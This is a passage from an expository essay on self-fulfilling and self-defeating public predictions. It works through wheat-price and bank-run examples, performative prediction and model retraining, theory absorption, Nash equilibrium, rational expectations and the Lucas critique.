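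Lewis and Richardson's criticism seems right, but it applies only to predictions that the forecaster keeps to himself. A chooser who reads the prediction in a newspaper doesn't have to calculate it, so the Compatibility Premise is no longer needed, and Harel's game ends as before. Lewis and Richardson themselves assume that an announced prediction will fail against such a person.

Scriven thought that something still determines his contrapredictive chooser's choice, and that an investigator may discover it afterwards and explain exactly why the person turned left. He noted that one could easily program a computer to behave in the same way, and nobody would conclude that it had escaped the laws of physics. His proof counts against the idea that determinism means predictability in principle, but he thought that it left determinism itself intact. It also leaves room for probabilistic forecasts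 of how people respond. *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies* (Grofman, 1974) argues that if people maximise their expected utility, a model can include both kinds of prophecy and still predict individual actions in terms of probability. Such a model helps a forecaster to estimate R, whether or not R has a fixed point.

### Responses that nobody foresaw

Sometimes a forecaster cannot estimate R because people respond in a way they have just invented. The economist Bruno Frey, whom Harel quotes, argued in 2018 that innovative reactions are "by definition not predictable", since people would otherwise already have used them. He thought that neither a very large game-theoretic model nor a learning machine could foresee them all.

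In Harel's example, a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, having established that no existing technology can stop it. He publishes the prediction, people believe it, and an engineer invents a device that prevents the collision. Harel concludes that a true public prediction is always impossible in such cases, because nobody can define the reaction function.

The physicist didn't know that the engineer would succeed, but he couldn't have made a correct announcement even if he had known. If he had announced that the asteroid would miss, and everyone had believed him, the engineer would have stayed at home and the asteroid would have hit. Each of the two possible announcements makes itself false, as in the election with the jump at 50 percent. The example therefore can't show what ignorance of R does by itself.

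A change to the wheat example separates the two problems. The economist believes that the price will be 12 − 0.5P when the expected price is P, so he publishes a forecast of 8. This low forecast prompts a grower to invent a cheap way of storing grain, which takes some wheat off the market and raises the price by 2 whatever the expected price. The true reaction function is now 14 − 0.5P, and the actual price is 10. Harel's "always impossible" is too strong for this case, because a forecast of about 9.33 would have been correct and the economist might have guessed it by luck, although he had no good reason to believe it.

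Frey's argument also proves less than it may seem to. Nobody can describe an invention in detail before someone has made it, but a forecaster often doesn't need the details. If low forecasts have repeatedly led growers to find new ways of storing, selling or using wheat, the economist can allow for the average effect of these inventions without knowing what the next one will be. He will do badly when the invention is unlike anything in his records, but then a private forecast may fail too. Harel grants that people are inventive whether or not anyone has made a prediction about them. He claims only that a forecast can provoke inventions that would otherwise have been very unlikely. For example, hardly anyone would build a device to deflect asteroids unless astronomers had said that an asteroid was coming.

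The physicist could have avoided the problem by announcing that the asteroid will hit unless someone finds a way to stop it. That statement is true whatever the engineer does, and it is probably what the public would have understood him to mean. The wheat economist can also publish a conditional forecast, such as that the price will be 6 if growers keep expecting 12. But once they read it, most will stop expecting 12 and will want to know what the price will be then.

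## Reaching a stable prediction by repeated revision

The wheat economist could solve an equation to find the correct forecast of 8 because he knew the growers' reaction function. If he doesn't know it, he can publish a forecast, wait for the harvest, publish the resulting price as his next forecast, and repeat. This applies R repeatedly, provided that growers believe every forecast and nothing else in the market changes. Whether he reaches the fixed point depends on how strongly the growers respond.

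The table compares the earlier market with one in which growers respond more strongly. A forecast of 8 would come true in both markets, and the economist's first forecast in each is 6.

| Forecast | R(P) = 12 − 0.5P | Distance from 8 | R(P) = 20 − 1.5P | Distance from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Second | 9 | +1 | 11 | +3 |
| Third | 7.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −4.5 |
| Fourth | 8.25 | +0.25 | 14.75 | +6.75 |

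In the first market, the forecasts alternate above and below 8, and each misses it by half as much as the one before. In the second, each miss is one and a half times as large as the one before. The formula would soon give a negative price. If the price has to stay between 0 and 20, the forecasts end up alternating between those two values forever.

### What the slope does

When the reaction function is a straight line, R(P) = a + bP, its slope b is how much the price changes when the forecast rises by one. The fixed point is a/(1 − b), and each revision multiplies the forecast's difference from it by b. Forecasts therefore converge from any starting point if b is between −1 and 1. If b is −1, they alternate between two values, and if b is below −1, they move further from the fixed point each time. If R is curved, its slope at the fixed point determines whether forecasts that start nearby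 converge to it.

For growers, b is negative, so successive forecasts fall on alternate sides of the fixed point. For depositors, b is positive, so the forecasts either approach the fixed point from one side or move away from it in one direction.

Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. Starting 2 away from the correct price, the economist gets within a cent after eight revisions if the slope is −0.5, but needs 104 if it is −0.95. With one wheat harvest a year, each revision may take a year. He also never reaches the correct price exactly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the statistical version of this problem, notes that repeated revision of a predictive model also converges only in the infinite limit, so in practice people stop once the changes are small enough.

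He can do better by taking smaller steps, such as publishing the midpoint between his last forecast and the price that followed it. The forecasts in the second market then run 6, 8.5, 7.875, 8.03. Smaller steps work here because the growers' response makes him overshoot. They wouldn't help with depositors whose slope is above 1, because each revision would still move the forecast away from the stable prediction.

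The forecaster can also use his failed forecasts to calculate the fixed point. R. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that when the response is linear, two revisions are enough to find it, even if further revisions would diverge. In the second market, the forecast rose from 6 to 11, and the price then fell from 11 to 3.5. The slope is therefore −7.5/5, or −1.5, so the intercept a is 20 and the fixed point is 20/2.5, or 8. This calculation is valid only if growers respond in the same way in both seasons.

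### Stable models and optimal models

A company that uses a predictive model often finds that the world has changed since it collected its data, partly because of the model. It retrains the model on newer data, and later has to retrain it again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general theory of this process. The wheat economist is the simplest case, because his model is a single number and the number that best fits last season's data is last season's price.

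In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when someone puts the model to use, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss, a penalty for the model's error on a case Z. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θₛ),

and a model θₒ is performatively optimal if

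θₒ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Here "argmin" means the θ that makes the average loss smallest. The formulas differ only in the data used to evaluate each model. If θₛ is stable, no other model has a lower average loss on the data that θₛ produced, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. Optimality instead compares models by the loss each would have on the data that it would itself have produced.

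Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time if the forecaster says 50 percent, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75 percent, because heads then comes up 75 percent of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83 percent, even though heads then comes up only 77 percent of the time. Exaggerating makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which reduces the average squared error by more than the inaccurate forecast adds to it. The election forecaster who scored best by announcing a certain victory had the same incentive to exaggerate.

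### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. The three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.
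- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning the least amount by which it curves upwards around its minimum. A large γ pins down the best-fitting model firmly, so that a small change in the data cannot move it far.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1 under the condition. With squared error, β and γ are equal, and for the wheat forecast ε is the absolute value of the slope b, so the condition holds when b is between −1 and 1. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that this measure of feedback also determines whether a retrained model can give valid margins of error.

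Weak influence alone does not guarantee that retraining converges. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is proportional to the outcome times θ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so γ is zero. If the last model was positive, retraining gives −1, and retraining again gives 1. The model then alternates between these extremes however small ε is, even though 0 is a stable model.

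Retraining can also converge when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using financial records of 18,357 people and assuming that applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. A method that adjusts the model by one small step per round also converged when responses were weak, even though none of the strengths tested met the condition proved to guarantee that it converges. The applicants' responses were invented, so the simulation tests the mathematics but is not evidence of how real applicants behave.

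### Believing a model and being subject to it

Growers respond to a forecast because they believe it, but D(θ) covers any way a model can change the data. In Perdomo and colleagues' first example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely even if the borrower doesn't know that a model exists. The applicants in the simulation, however, need some idea of what the bank rewards in order to adjust their records. House prices are closer to the wheat market. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites evidence that the estimates published by Zillow, an American property website, directly affect sale prices, presumably because buyers and sellers take them seriously.

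Only some cases of performative prediction are therefore reflexive, because reflexivity requires people to hold beliefs about the theory. The condition for convergence is the same whether or not a case is reflexive, since it depends on the size of the response and not on its cause. The cause still matters to anyone who wants to stop the response. Keeping the wheat economist's forecast secret would have prevented the response to it, but the bank's prediction raises the borrower's interest rate just as much when it is secret as when it is published.

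### When the influence is strong

Several papers from 2026 address what can be done when the condition fails. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty extends beyond retraining. Once εβ/γ is appreciably above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for that problem. The result holds even for squared error and a linear response. It is consistent with the easy calculation for wheat because it concerns the worst cases among models with many parameters, each confined to a limited range, where changing one parameter can affect the data relevant to all the others.

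When a prediction strongly affects the outcome, Hardt stabilizes retraining by adding a penalty for large predictions. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so the prediction affects viewing even if viewers have no beliefs about it. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes based on its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of viewing. Ordinary retraining raises the prediction from 10 minutes to 25, then to 47.5, and so on without limit. The only fixed point is −20 minutes, which is impossible because viewing time can't be negative. With a penalty equal to the square of the prediction, the prediction settles at 20 minutes, but people then watch for 40.

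The penalised prediction is thus stable under retraining but wrong by half. If every video responds in the same way, all the predictions are wrong by the same proportion, so they still rank the videos by quality. A ranking may be all a platform needs, but it would not help a wheat grower. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that adding a penalty like this can remove the meaningful equilibria of the original problem.

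In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) instead let the forecaster choose at random among several models. Their mixture is stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data the mixture produced. They prove that any "no-regret" algorithm can find such a mixture, however people respond. A no-regret algorithm is a learning procedure whose average loss over a long run comes close to that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, whatever the data are. The forecaster runs the algorithm and then draws at random from the models the algorithm used along the way. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) derives the existence of stable mixtures directly from the minimax theorem of game theory.

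The result covers responses that change abruptly, which are common when officials act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold become much more likely to graduate because schools give them extra help. This effect doesn't require the pupils to know or believe the prediction.

In the simplest case of this kind, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is one half or more, and 1 if it is less. No single forecast is stable, and retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. If the forecaster retrains on all past outcomes instead, a first forecast of 0 is followed by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and the forecasts approach one half. About half of the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, so no constant forecast would have done better on that record. The forecaster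 therefore no longer has a reason to revise, even though every forecast near one half misses by about one half.

### Accuracy on average

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returns to the question that Grunberg and Modigliani asked. They had proved that a correct forecast exists, and he wanted to know whether a forecaster who doesn't know the reaction function can find one efficiently. He proves that she can always find forecasts that are accurate in the following sense. Let x be what she knows about a case, p her forecast and y the outcome. For every test c in a collection that she has chosen beforehand,

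|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ a small tolerance.

A test gives each case's error a weight, c. If c is 1 for every case, the average forecast must match the average outcome. If c is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the errors must also cancel out among smokers. Other tests weight the errors by the forecast itself, to check whether high forecasts tend to be too high. A forecaster that passes all of these tests within the tolerance is called multicalibrated. The tolerance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases the forecaster has observed, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

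Perdomo assumes that outcomes lie in a bounded range, that the forecaster is free to randomise, and that a forecast can affect the outcome but not the features it was based on. For example, a prediction of heart disease may change a patient's treatment but not his age or how much he used to smoke. The outcome may depend on the features and the announced forecast in any way, even discontinuously, and it doesn't matter whether the patient believes the forecast or only his doctor acts on it.

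One of the algorithms that Perdomo uses shows why jumps do no harm. Before each new case, the algorithm adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast) for each possible forecast, giving more weight to past cases and forecasts that resemble the new case and that possible forecast. A positive total means that similar forecasts have been too low. If the total is still positive at the highest possible forecast, the algorithm announces that forecast. If the total is negative at the lowest, it announces the lowest. Otherwise the total must be zero somewhere in the range, and the algorithm announces a forecast where it is zero. After n cases, the forecaster handles each new case by picking at random one of the n rules she has used.

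Like Perdomo, Grunberg and Modigliani looked for a point where a continuous function crosses zero. Their function was the gap between outcome and forecast, so they had to assume that people respond continuously. Perdomo's function is a weighted sum of past errors, which is continuous because the forecaster chooses continuous weights. He therefore needs continuity in the forecaster's own calculations, where she can ensure it, rather than in people's responses.

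In return, he accepts a weaker kind of accuracy. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. No forecast is exactly right, because the probability drops from 51 percent to 49 as the forecast passes 50. But if the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 50 percent and announcing slightly more, the event happens about 51 percent of the time after the first announcement and 49 percent after the second, so the two errors cancel. The forecasts then pass any test that treats almost identical forecasts almost identically.

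At an exact fixed point, the forecast that people hear comes true, or at least gives the right probability. Here, each announcement is off by a point and only the average is right. Perdomo describes the simplest form of his guarantee, in which c always equals 1, as the one that Grunberg and Modigliani considered. That is right if the forecaster makes a single definite forecast, but if she randomises, the average forecast can match the average outcome even when no individual forecast is right. His guarantee also needs many cases for the errors to cancel. A hospital may see enough patients in a month, but an economist who forecasts one national price a year would have to wait decades.

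The example also shows why an accurate forecast may be undesirable. With forecasts around 50 percent, the event is as unpredictable as a coin toss and the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst any forecast could achieve in this example. If the forecaster always announced 0, the event would happen 1 percent of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01. Always announcing 100 percent would do equally well. Each of these constant forecasts is off by one percentage point. The forecasts in the accurate mixture are also off by one point, but the errors of a constant forecast all go in the same direction, so it fails the test of calibration. A forecaster who insists on calibration would leave the event as uncertain as possible, when she could have made it almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. Squared error doesn't measure which of those outcomes is better, since that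 depends on whether the event is a recovery or a relapse.

### When success changes the response

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution of data. This is doubtful for forecasts that affect outcomes through people's beliefs, because people judge forecasters by their record. Aligica's *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* (2009) identifies the "prestige loop" as the key concept in the work of Richard Henshel, the sociologist who objected to the assumption of continuity. In such a loop, a successful prediction makes the forecaster more credible, so more people act on the next prediction, which changes the reaction function.

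The success of one self-fulfilling prediction helps the next one succeed. After Smith's bank fails, as the economist with the worthless theories predicted, more depositors will believe the economist's next announcement, which makes it more likely to come true. His reputation grows with each success, although his theories are no better than before.

In the wheat market, a correct forecast can win the economist more believers, which changes what the next correct forecast is. When half the growers believe him and the rest expect 12, the correct forecast is 7.2. Suppose he publishes it, the price is 7.2, and by the next season everyone trusts him. If he publishes 7.2 again, the price is 8.4. Growing trust also makes the slope steeper, because more growers respond to each change in the forecast. In the market where R(P) = 20 − 1.5P when everyone believes him, the slope is −1.5 times the share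 of believers. Repeated revision therefore converges if fewer than two-thirds of growers believe him and diverges if more do. A good record could make his method fail, and the failures might then lose him enough believers to make it work again.

Working out R from two revisions can also give the wrong answer if trust changes between them. Suppose half the growers in the first market believe a forecast of 6, so the price is 7.5. The economist then publishes 7.5, everyone believes him, and the price is 8.25. He calculates a slope of +0.5 and a fixed point of 9, as if growers behaved like depositors. But if he publishes 9, the price is 7.5. Hardt notes that the calculation fails when the response varies over time. He also proves that if the feedback always stays below a fixed limit smaller than 1, the effect of the initial forecast dies away, though the forecasts may never settle on one value.

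The algorithms Perdomo relies on still work in a prestige loop as long as the forecaster keeps running them. Their guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one produced by growers whose trust rises and falls with her record. If she stops learning and picks at random from her old rules, the guarantee no longer holds, because she developed those rules when growers' trust in her was higher or lower than it is now.

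## Theories that must hold when everyone knows them

The economist's forecasts go wrong because his model leaves out the growers' changing trust. Many economists have therefore tried to include people's knowledge of a theory in the theory itself, and to keep only theories that would still hold if everyone knew them. A theory meets this standard if people who accept it and act on it continue to behave as it describes.

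Morgenstern raised this problem when he wrote about theory absorption. He thought a theory's effect on an economy depends on how widely participants accept the theory and whether they can observe the economy's present state. He also thought studying absorption would make economists "more modest" about how much they had understood.

### When someone has absorbed a theory

Dacey (1976), in *Theory Absorption and the Testability of Economic Theory*, used inductive logic to make Morgenstern's idea exact. On his account, a person absorbs a theory by accepting it over its competitors, and accepts the one with the best expected balance of truth and information. The less probable a theory g was to begin with, the more informative it is, so Dacey measures its information as 1 − P(g). Accepting g gains that amount if g is true and loses P(g), the information in its denial, if g is false. Given evidence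 e, the expected gain comes to

U(g|e) = P(g|e) − P(g),

which is how far the evidence has raised the theory's probability.

Suppose one theory predicts the wheat price to the nearest cent from rainfall, and the evidence raises its probability from 10 percent to 60. Another predicts only that large harvests lower the price, and its probability rises from 70 percent to 90. Growers who reason as Dacey describes will absorb the rainfall theory because its probability rose by 50 points and the harvest theory's by only 20, although the harvest theory is still more likely to be true.

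People also interpret evidence with the help of other theories. Dacey distinguishes instrumentalists, who treat such a theory T as a device for organising data, from realists, who take it to describe the world. An instrumentalist measures another theory's gain from its probability before he considered T, while a realist measures it from its probability given T. They can therefore come to hold different theories even when they agree on the evidence and on every probability. Suppose T alone raises the probability of theory g from 10 percent to 40 and leaves its rival h at 20, and the evidence then brings g to 50 and h to 45. The instrumentalist absorbs g, because it has gained 40 points and h has gained 25. The realist counts only the 10 points g gained after T was taken into account, so he absorbs h.

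### Can anyone test consumer theory?

Dacey's main application is to experiments on what people buy. According to the traditional theory of the consumer, people value goods themselves. The theory predicts that a buyer will buy less of a good if its price rises and she receives just enough extra income to make up for the rise. The economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed instead that people value the characteristics that goods supply, such as warmth or nourishment. If each good supplies only one characteristic, which no other good supplies, Lancaster's theory reduces to the traditional one. Otherwise, Dacey argues, the prediction about price rises holds only under conditions that depend on how the buyer values the characteristics, which no experimenter can observe or control.

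If a subject buys more after a compensated price rise, the traditional theory may therefore be wrong, or the subject may have switched to Lancaster's. The experimenter's own instructions could even cause the switch. Dacey shows that subjects who start with the traditional theory will keep it if every new concept they meet has an explicit definition. If a concept means different things in different contexts, instrumentalists and realists keep the theory under different conditions, and he concludes that nothing can guarantee that both will. The experimenter can offer an explicit definition of B but cannot tell, "short of mind reading", which definition each subject has adopted.

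Two steps in this argument are weak. Dacey's theorems give sufficient conditions for keeping a theory, but he doesn't show that the conditions for instrumentalists and realists can't both hold. His use of Lancaster also proves less than he suggests. By his own equations, the prediction about price rises can fail only when the subject must spend her whole budget and every good in her basket is, at the margin, useless or harmful to her. A shopper who can keep unspent money would stop buying before that point.

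But his general warning doesn't depend on Lancaster. If one subject treats a choice as a gamble and another thinks the outcome is certain, their combined behaviour is a poor test of any theory that assumes they see the problem the same way.

### A theory that absorption destroys and one that it spares

Dacey later argued that the core, a concept from game theory, gives self-destroying predictions about markets with two sides. The core is the set of outcomes that no group of traders could improve on by dealing only with one another. Suppose three farmers each have a load of wheat that is worthless to them unless they sell it, and two millers each want one load and would pay up to 10 for it. At any price above zero, the farmer left without a buyer could offer a miller a slightly lower price, and both would gain. The only price in the core is therefore zero, which gives the millers all the gains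 from trade.

Morgenstern and Schwödiauer (1976), in *Competition and collusion in bilateral markets*, examined markets of this kind. Rosenmüller (2000), in *The Endogenous Formation of Cartels*, notes that the core and several related concepts tend to favour the scarcer side of such markets excessively. Farmers who know the theory can anticipate this, which gives them a reason to sell as a single group and share the proceeds. If the group gets a price of 5 for each of the two loads, each of the three farmers receives 3.33 instead of nothing, and the prediction of a zero price is false because the farmers knew it.

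But a farmer who leaves the group and sells to a miller for 4 does better than 3.33, and the miller pays less than 5. The theory of the core allows such deals, so it implies that the cartel will break up. Whether knowing the prediction makes it false depends on whether the farmers can hold one another to their agreement. A theory that allows for cartels may do better. Rosenmüller shows that stable sets, an older solution concept from von Neumann and Morgenstern, can give considerable profits to the more numerous side.

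Dacey thought the random-walk theory of share prices, by contrast, was absorption-proof. According to this theory, past prices don't help predict whether a share will go up or down next. A theory that shares rise every Friday would become false if traders believed it, because they would buy on Thursday and so move the rise to Thursday. Traders who believe the random-walk theory have no pattern to exploit, so their belief gives them no reason to trade in a way that would create one.

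The random-walk theory, which holds that past changes in share prices don't predict future ones, may be true only if some traders doubt it. Suppose bad news about a company spreads slowly, so that one fall in its share price tends to follow another. Traders who look for such patterns will sell at the first fall and thereby remove the pattern. If every trader accepted the theory, nobody would look, and the pattern would remain. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a related argument in 1980, that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to collect it.

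### Nash's argument

In 1935, long before he wrote about absorption, Morgenstern attacked theories that credit everyone with perfect foresight. The economics blog post *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (Uneasy Money, 2017) recounts his argument that perfect foresight contradicts itself. His example, which he later used in game theory, was Moriarty pursuing Sherlock Holmes by train. If either man foresaw where the other would get off, he would change his own plan, and then the other would have to change his.

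The mathematician John Nash found a condition that a prediction must meet to escape this regress. In his 1950 doctoral thesis, he asked what a rational prediction of rational play could be. He assumed that there is only one such prediction, that the players can work it out themselves, and that knowing it gives none of them a reason to depart from it. If the prediction assigned a player a choice that was not her best reply to the others' predicted choices, she would know this and choose something better, and the prediction would fail. The prediction must therefore assign every player a best reply to the others' choices, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

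A small game that Myerson takes from the economist Gordon Tullock in *Value of Game Theory* shows how this works. Two players choose at the same time, and one pays the other.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses C | Player 1 wins $5 | Player 2 wins $5 |
| Player 1 chooses D | Player 2 wins $1 | Player 1 wins $1 |

Suppose a theorist predicts that player 1 will choose C and player 2 will choose A. Player 2 knows the prediction, expects C, and chooses B to win $5 instead of losing $5. If the theorist predicts C and B, player 1 will switch to D. If he predicts D and B, player 2 will switch to A, and if he predicts D and A, player 1 will switch to C. Every definite prediction therefore fails once the players know it. Predicting that both will toss a fair coin also fails, because if player 2 expects C half the time, she will win an average of $2 by choosing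 B and lose an average of $2 by choosing A, so she will choose B every time.

The only prediction that passes Nash's test is that player 1 will choose C one time in six and player 2 will choose A half the time. Each option then gives the player choosing it an average payoff of zero. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise.

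Players who know this prediction have no reason either to depart from it or to follow it. If player 2 chooses A half the time, player 1 does equally well on average whatever he does. Tullock objected that a player who dislikes risk would choose D, because it puts only $1 at stake. Myerson replies that this calls for a second model that includes the players' attitudes to risk. He also takes up John Harsanyi's suggestion that nobody has to toss a coin. Each player has small private reasons for preferring one option, which the theorist has left out and the other player can't observe. When the two options are almost equally good, these reasons settle the choice, which looks random to everyone else.

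Myerson argues for assuming that the players know the theory. He calls players intelligent if they know at least as much about their situation as the social scientist who studies it. If the scientist's model is right, intelligent players know it. The scientist knows that they all know it, so each player must know that too, and so on without end. A theorist who drops this assumption is claiming to understand the game better than the people playing it.

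### Rational expectations

In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed a similar assumption for markets, that firms' expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. He developed the idea for farm prices, where economists usually assumed that farmers expect last year's price to continue. In the wheat market where the price is 12 − 0.5P when growers expect P, this expectation is too high one year and too low the next. Anyone who noticed could make money, for example by storing grain or selling forecasts to the growers. Muth concluded that a theory shouldn't assume such easy profits. Under his assumption, called rational expectations, growers expect 8 and the price is 8, apart from the effects of unpredictable events such as bad weather.

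This is Grunberg and Modigliani's correct public forecast, without the forecaster. Muth himself wrote that, under his hypothesis, a public prediction in their sense will have no substantial effect unless the forecaster has inside information. The growers already expect 8, so an economist who publishes 8 tells them nothing new. Jordan's forecaster, who knew about the foreign harvest, did have inside information.

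A rational-expectations model contains no reflexivity because its subjects already forecast as if they believed it. But if real growers expect 12, the model is wrong about them, and it may become right only when someone teaches it to them.

Thomas Sargent, who did much to bring Muth's idea into macroeconomics, described it in 1993 as putting economists and the people they model on an equal footing. The people in the model should be able to forecast as well as the economist who built it. He later called this a "communism of models", because the agents, the statistician and God all share the same model. But Sargent also saw that the footing is not really equal, because a statistician has to estimate the slope of −0.5 from years of data and is never sure of it, while the growers in her model already know it.

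### Inflation and the Lucas critique

Robert Lucas turned the idea against government policy in 1976. Suppose that unemployment, in percent, is

u = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. If prices rise faster than expected, labour is cheap for employers, so they hire more people. For many years, inflation has varied unpredictably around 2 percent, and everyone has expected 2. A statistician who has never thought about expectations will find that u = 7 − 0.5π fits her data perfectly.

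A government that wants unemployment of 4 percent reads this equation and raises inflation to 6 percent. The policy works if the rise surprises people. But once they expect 6 percent inflation, they ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 6 percent while inflation stays at 6 percent. The equation was correct for the earlier years and would have remained correct under the earlier policy. Lucas's critique is that a relationship estimated under one policy can't be relied on to predict the effects of another, because the relationship depends on people's expectations, which change with the policy.

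People only have to notice that prices are rising by 6 percent a year for this to happen, even if they don't know the statistician's equation. The Lucas critique therefore covers more cases than reflexivity, though the two overlap when people learn that the government believes the equation and raise their wage demands before inflation changes. The remedy in both cases is to put πᵉ into the model and assume that people expect the policy the government actually follows. The corrected theory, that steady inflation at any rate leaves unemployment at 6 percent, can be public without harm.

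Inflation and unemployment rose together in the United States in the 1970s, which counts against the statistician's equation but is weaker evidence for rational expectations. Milton Friedman had argued in 1967 that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last, assuming only that expectations eventually catch up with inflation.

An announced cut in inflation is a sharper test of rational expectations. Suppose the government promises to cut inflation from 6 percent to 2, and does so. If everyone believed the promise, unemployment stays at 6 percent, but if they still expected 6 percent inflation, it rises to 8. When the Federal Reserve brought American inflation down from above 13 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 1983, unemployment reached 10.8 percent. Defenders of rational expectations can answer that people had good reason to doubt that the Fed would persist. Sargent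 argued in 1982 that several European hyperinflations of the 1920s had ended quickly, and with modest economic losses, because governments credibly changed their policies. This defence is fair only if we can judge a policy's credibility before seeing how it turns out, because otherwise the hypothesis fits any result.

### A false theory can pass

A theory that survives publicity may still be false. The economist with worthless theories predicted that Smith's bank would collapse, and his prediction would hold up just as well if everybody knew it. A theory can also survive because nobody's behaviour depends on it. If growers accept a mistaken account of why their great-grandparents grew wheat, they will plant the same fields as before.

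A theory can also fail the test and still be true. The private forecast of 6, for example, was right about growers who had not heard it. Nash and Muth give a condition for theories that people will know, so it can't help us choose among theories about people who won't know them.

Even among public theories, the condition may rule out very little. Suppose all depositors believe that their bank is in danger whenever the mayor catches a cold. Each of them then does best to withdraw when he catches one, and the bank fails. The same would happen with any other signal they all believed in. Each of these theories passes Nash's test of knowledge, although they predict that the bank will fail at different times. Nash's argument assumed that there is only one rational prediction, which is false here.

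Myerson accepts that game theory can predict less when a game has several equilibria. In one of his examples, the police regularly arrest the same two suspects for crimes that carry up to six days in jail. A suspect who confesses takes one day off his own expected sentence and adds five to the other's. In one equilibrium, each stays silent as long as the other did so last time. In another, both confess every time, and in a third, they stay silent when they are innocent and confess when they are guilty. Myerson expects the outcome to depend on whether they see each other as comrades or rivals, and he leaves that question to psychologists and anthropologists. Anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium can make them expect it and so bring it about.

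### Learning the model

Real growers don't start out knowing that the price will be 8. Defenders of rational expectations reply that growers can learn it, and economists such as Margaret Bray, Albert Marcet, Sargent, George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja have studied when they will.

In the market where growers respond strongly, the price is 20 − 1.5P, and repeated revision drove the forecasts away from 8. But if the growers first expect 6, and from then on expect the average of all the prices they have seen, their expectations run 6, 11, 7.25, 7.88, 7.95, and settle at 8. They reach 8 without being told the theory or knowing the slope.

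To see why, let b be the slope of the reaction function and n the number of prices in the average. Adding one more price multiplies the average's distance from the fixed point by

(n + b)/(n + 1).

If b is below 1, this factor is eventually positive and less than 1, and the distance shrinks to zero; if b is above 1, the distance grows. Averaging therefore works with a slope of −1.5, where publishing last season's price failed. It also rules out some equilibria when there are several. If depositors could settle at a full run, no run, or an unstable point in between, they will not learn their way to the unstable point, but they may still end up at either extreme.

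Convergence can take too long to matter. With a slope of 0.95, the growers' average would need more than a million seasons to halve its distance from the fixed point. In 2009, Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes and colleagues reported an experiment in which people repeatedly forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts. The price soon settled near its fixed point when the slope was about −0.95. With a slope of about 0.95, participants' forecasts stayed close to one another, but the price typically drifted above and below the fixed point for long periods. Rational expectations may therefore describe wheat growers with enough experience reasonably well, but they are a much less safe assumption for markets in which people buy because they expect others to buy.

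Palacio-Vera reaches a similar view from a model in which people revise their expectations after each error. If enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, the group can reach a stable outcome even when forecasters don't know how much people believe them. Nash also had a second justification for equilibrium that did not require players to know the theory. He imagined large populations playing a game many times and gradually learning which choices pay. This works only in some games. If both players in Tullock's game always choose the best reply to the other's past record, the proportions of their choices approach the equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this happens in all two-player games in which one side wins what the other loses. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which players who follow the same rule cycle through their choices forever.

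People also learn from experience only about what they have tried. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993, in which people are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about the rest. Suppose one person proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A proposer who believes that everyone rejects less than half will always offer half, and everyone will accept. He may be wrong about what would happen if he offered 40 percent, but he will never find out because he never makes that offer.

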